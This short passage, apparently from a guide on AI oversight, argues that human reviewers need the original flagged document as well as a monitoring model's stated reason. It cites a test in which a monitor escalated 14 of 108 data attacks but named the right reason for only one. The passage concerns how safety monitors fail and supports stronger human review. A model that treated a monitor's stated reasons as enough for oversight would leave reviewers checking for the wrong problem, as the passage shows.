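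The reviewer should see the original document and not only the model's reason for flagging it. In one test by Choi and colleagues, a monitoring system referred 14 of 108 data attacks to a person but gave the correct reason for only one of them. A reviewer who relied on the stated reasons would have checked for the wrong problem in the other 13.
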